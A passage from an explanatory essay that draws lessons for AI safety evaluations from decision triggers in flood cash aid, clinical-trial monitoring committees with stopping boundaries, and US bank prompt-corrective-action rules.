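A bigger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash. Families who received $53 after the flood might also have eaten better, so most of these results don't show how much of the benefit came from the forecast and how much from the money. The preparations are better evidence for acting early, because families can't use money that arrives in October to move livestock in July. But the payment may have prompted those preparations partly by serving as a warning, since only 60% of the comparison group reported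 hearing any early warning.

The estimates have also changed between versions. The 2021 paper found that the cash made households 36% less likely to go a day without eating, and the 2026 paper found 62%. The 2026 paper also found a significant increase in the number of preparations, which the 2021 paper did not. The two papers define their comparison groups differently, and the 2021 paper included households that staff couldn't reach by phone. The 2021 paper and a 2024 working-paper version, *The importance of being early*, also claimed that cash helped more if it came a day sooner. In 2026 the researchers called this result exploratory because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

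A false alarm would have done little damage, because the money would still have bought food for very poor families. The World Food Programme could therefore act on a forecast that might have been wrong, which is much harder for an official who must evacuate a town.

### Who can stop a clinical trial

A drug company that pays for a clinical trial wants its product to succeed, but the product may be harming the people taking it. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside doctors and at least one statistician who review the results as they accumulate. The FDA, the US drug regulator, issued guidance in 2006 on how these committees should work.

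Only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports should normally see interim results broken down by treatment. The doctors treating the patients shouldn't see them, and neither should the sponsor, which is the company or agency responsible for the trial. A sponsor that knew these results could change the trial's goals or patient groups to favour its product, perhaps without meaning to. Committees hold an open session with the sponsor to discuss matters such as recruitment, then a closed one to compare the treatments.

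Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug has no effect and the committee uses the usual 5% significance level at each of four equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 13%. Committees therefore use stopping boundaries, which require much stronger evidence early in the trial.

One widely used boundary comes from the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. Let *z* be the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. At look *k* out of *K*, the boundary is

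*z* = *c* × √(*K* / *k*).

For four looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, *c* is about 2.024. The table applies this to an invented trial in which 4,000 patients are split into two equal groups and about 20% of the patients die.

| Look | Patients so far | Boundary for *z* | Equivalent P value | Gap in death rates at the boundary | Gap in number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.05 | 0.00005 | 10.2 points | 51 |
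| 2 | 2,000 | 2.86 | 0.004 | 5.1 points | 51 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2.34 | 0.019 | 3.4 points | 51 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2.02 | 0.043 | 2.6 points | 51 |

The last column shows that the committee should consider stopping whenever one group has about 51 more deaths than the other. Early in the trial, that is a very large gap, but by the end a modest difference between the drugs can produce it.

FDA guidance accepts weaker proof for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. The kidney-alert trial followed this principle. Halfway through recruitment, its guidelines called for stopping if the P value was 0.001 or less for benefit, or 0.005 or less for harm. But the monitoring board's analyses combined all six hospitals, so they weren't designed to catch extra deaths at two of them, and a stricter boundary wouldn't have changed that.

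When a trial's results cross a stopping boundary, the data monitoring committee usually recommends ending the trial. It may decide otherwise, for instance if a drug clearly works but new safety problems have made its overall value uncertain. The sponsor makes the final decision to end the trial, according to National Law Review's summary of the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which was still a draft in July 2026.

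The committee therefore has no veto, but a sponsor would find it hard to reject its advice without leaving a record with regulators. The FDA recommends that sponsors tell the agency about every safety recommendation the committee makes, and the law requires them to report some of the underlying findings. The ethics board at each hospital can also act on what it learns.

The committees are not fully independent either, since the sponsor usually chooses and pays the members. FDA guidance recommends that members have no other continuing financial ties to a commercial sponsor and no other role in the trial. FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent. The guidance can't show how often sponsors follow a committee's advice. Measuring that would require a count of committees' recommendations and the decisions that followed.

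### A legal deadline for closing banks

US banking law sets a deadline for closing a failing bank. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks by their capital relative to their assets. Capital is what would remain for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Regulators usually give riskier assets more weight in the comparison.

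| Category | Main capital threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must also take tougher steps, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
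| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must place the bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, or justify another course |

Banks must also pass other capital tests, and failing any can put a bank in a lower category. In receivership, an outside official takes over the bank and winds it up. The regulator can choose a different course only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors, agrees. They must renew this decision every 90 days. After roughly nine months, the law requires a receiver unless the regulator and the FDIC certify that the bank is viable and the bank also meets strict conditions.

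This rule has every part of a decision link, including a default action and a limit on overrides. Closing a bank while its equity still equaled 2% of its assets was meant to leave enough money to repay depositors without a loss to the insurance fund.

Prompt corrective action didn't prevent losses to the deposit insurance fund in the 2008 crisis. More than 300 banks failed, costing the fund almost $60 billion, according to a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for lack of capital caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that hadn't gone through the process.

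The main reason is that a bank's reported capital falls only when it recognises its losses. For example, a hypothetical bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million has equity of $8 million. If its loans lose $7 million of their value but it has recognised only $2 million of the loss, it reports equity of $6 million, or 6.1% of its assets. Its true equity is $1 million, or 1.1%, which is low enough to start the 90-day deadline, but it may have no equity left by the time it recognises the remaining losses.

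People can also interfere with the measure. In May 2008, the parent of IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, gave it $18 million in new capital. A senior official at its regulator let the bank count the money as though it had arrived by the end of March, which kept it in the top capital category. Regulators closed IndyMac that July, and its failure cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. Capital ratios also don't measure how quickly depositors might leave. Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalised in September 2008, when customers withdrew nearly $17 billion in about ten days and regulators closed it.

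The rule may have helped despite these failures. Regulators told the auditors that it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. A bank that found new investors in time to avoid receivership wouldn't appear among the failures. The auditors still wanted regulators to consider earlier triggers that didn't depend on capital, because measures such as loan quality had given warning sooner.

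### Conditions for a working trigger

The hospital alerts, flood payments, trial committees and bank closures suggest five conditions for a useful trigger. Only the first two have some support from comparisons within a single field. Bank auditors found measures that gave earlier warning than capital ratios, and the two kidney alerts suggest that it helps to call for a specific action. The other three conditions rest on comparisons between institutions that differ in many ways.

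| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The measure changes before the harm | River forecasts five to ten days ahead | Bank capital ratios |
| People have prepared an action | Cash, recipients and payment system in Bangladesh | The 2021 kidney alert |
| False alarms are tolerable | Cash that helps poor families even without a flood | 44 trivial alerts per hospital admission |
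| The people judging the result don't gain from it | Trial committees, for the most part | IndyMac's backdated capital |
| Overrides are limited | Written reasons and a 90-day limit for bank regulators | Drug alerts that a doctor can dismiss with a stated reason |

The conditions affect one another. Congress set the threshold for closing banks low because closing a sound bank by mistake would be very costly. Since the measure was also slow, banks were closed late. The World Food Programme could act early because its action cost little and was useful in any case. Limiting overrides makes sense only if the measure is good. If the medical centre had required its doctors to follow all 48 alerts, patients would have been worse off.

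AI evaluations meet the first condition for some decisions. OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra came early enough to restrict its release, but tests run just before a launch come too late for decisions about training and internal use. Like capital ratios, capability scores can look reassuring for too long. A ratio falls only when the bank recognises its losses, and a score rises only when evaluators draw out what the model can do. In both cases, the organisation that produces the number would prefer it to look reassuring.

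Companies have prepared some actions in advance. OpenAI, for example, ties responses to its High and Critical thresholds and has a 30-minute pause rule. But most companies' frameworks are vague about major steps such as pausing. If a model got a bad score at one of those companies, people would have to work out a response afterward, as they did with the first kidney alert.

Developers don't publish how often their tests and monitors raise false alarms, so nobody outside the companies can judge whether the rate is tolerable. Under the cost-loss rule, briefly pausing a test run is worthwhile even with many false alarms, but cancelling a launch requires a more accurate test.

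AI evaluations mostly lack the independence of drug trial monitoring. A drug sponsor normally can't see the interim comparison between treatment groups, but an AI company usually runs the tests itself, sees the scores first and sets the thresholds. METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to a trial committee's, but METR has no formal role in recommending whether to release a model.

The clearest failure is in the rules for overriding safety advice. Bank regulators who leave a failing bank open must document the decision and renew it every 90 days, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require its chief executive to give written reasons for rejecting his safety advisers' recommendation. Proposals for compulsory approval before release would limit his power to override them.
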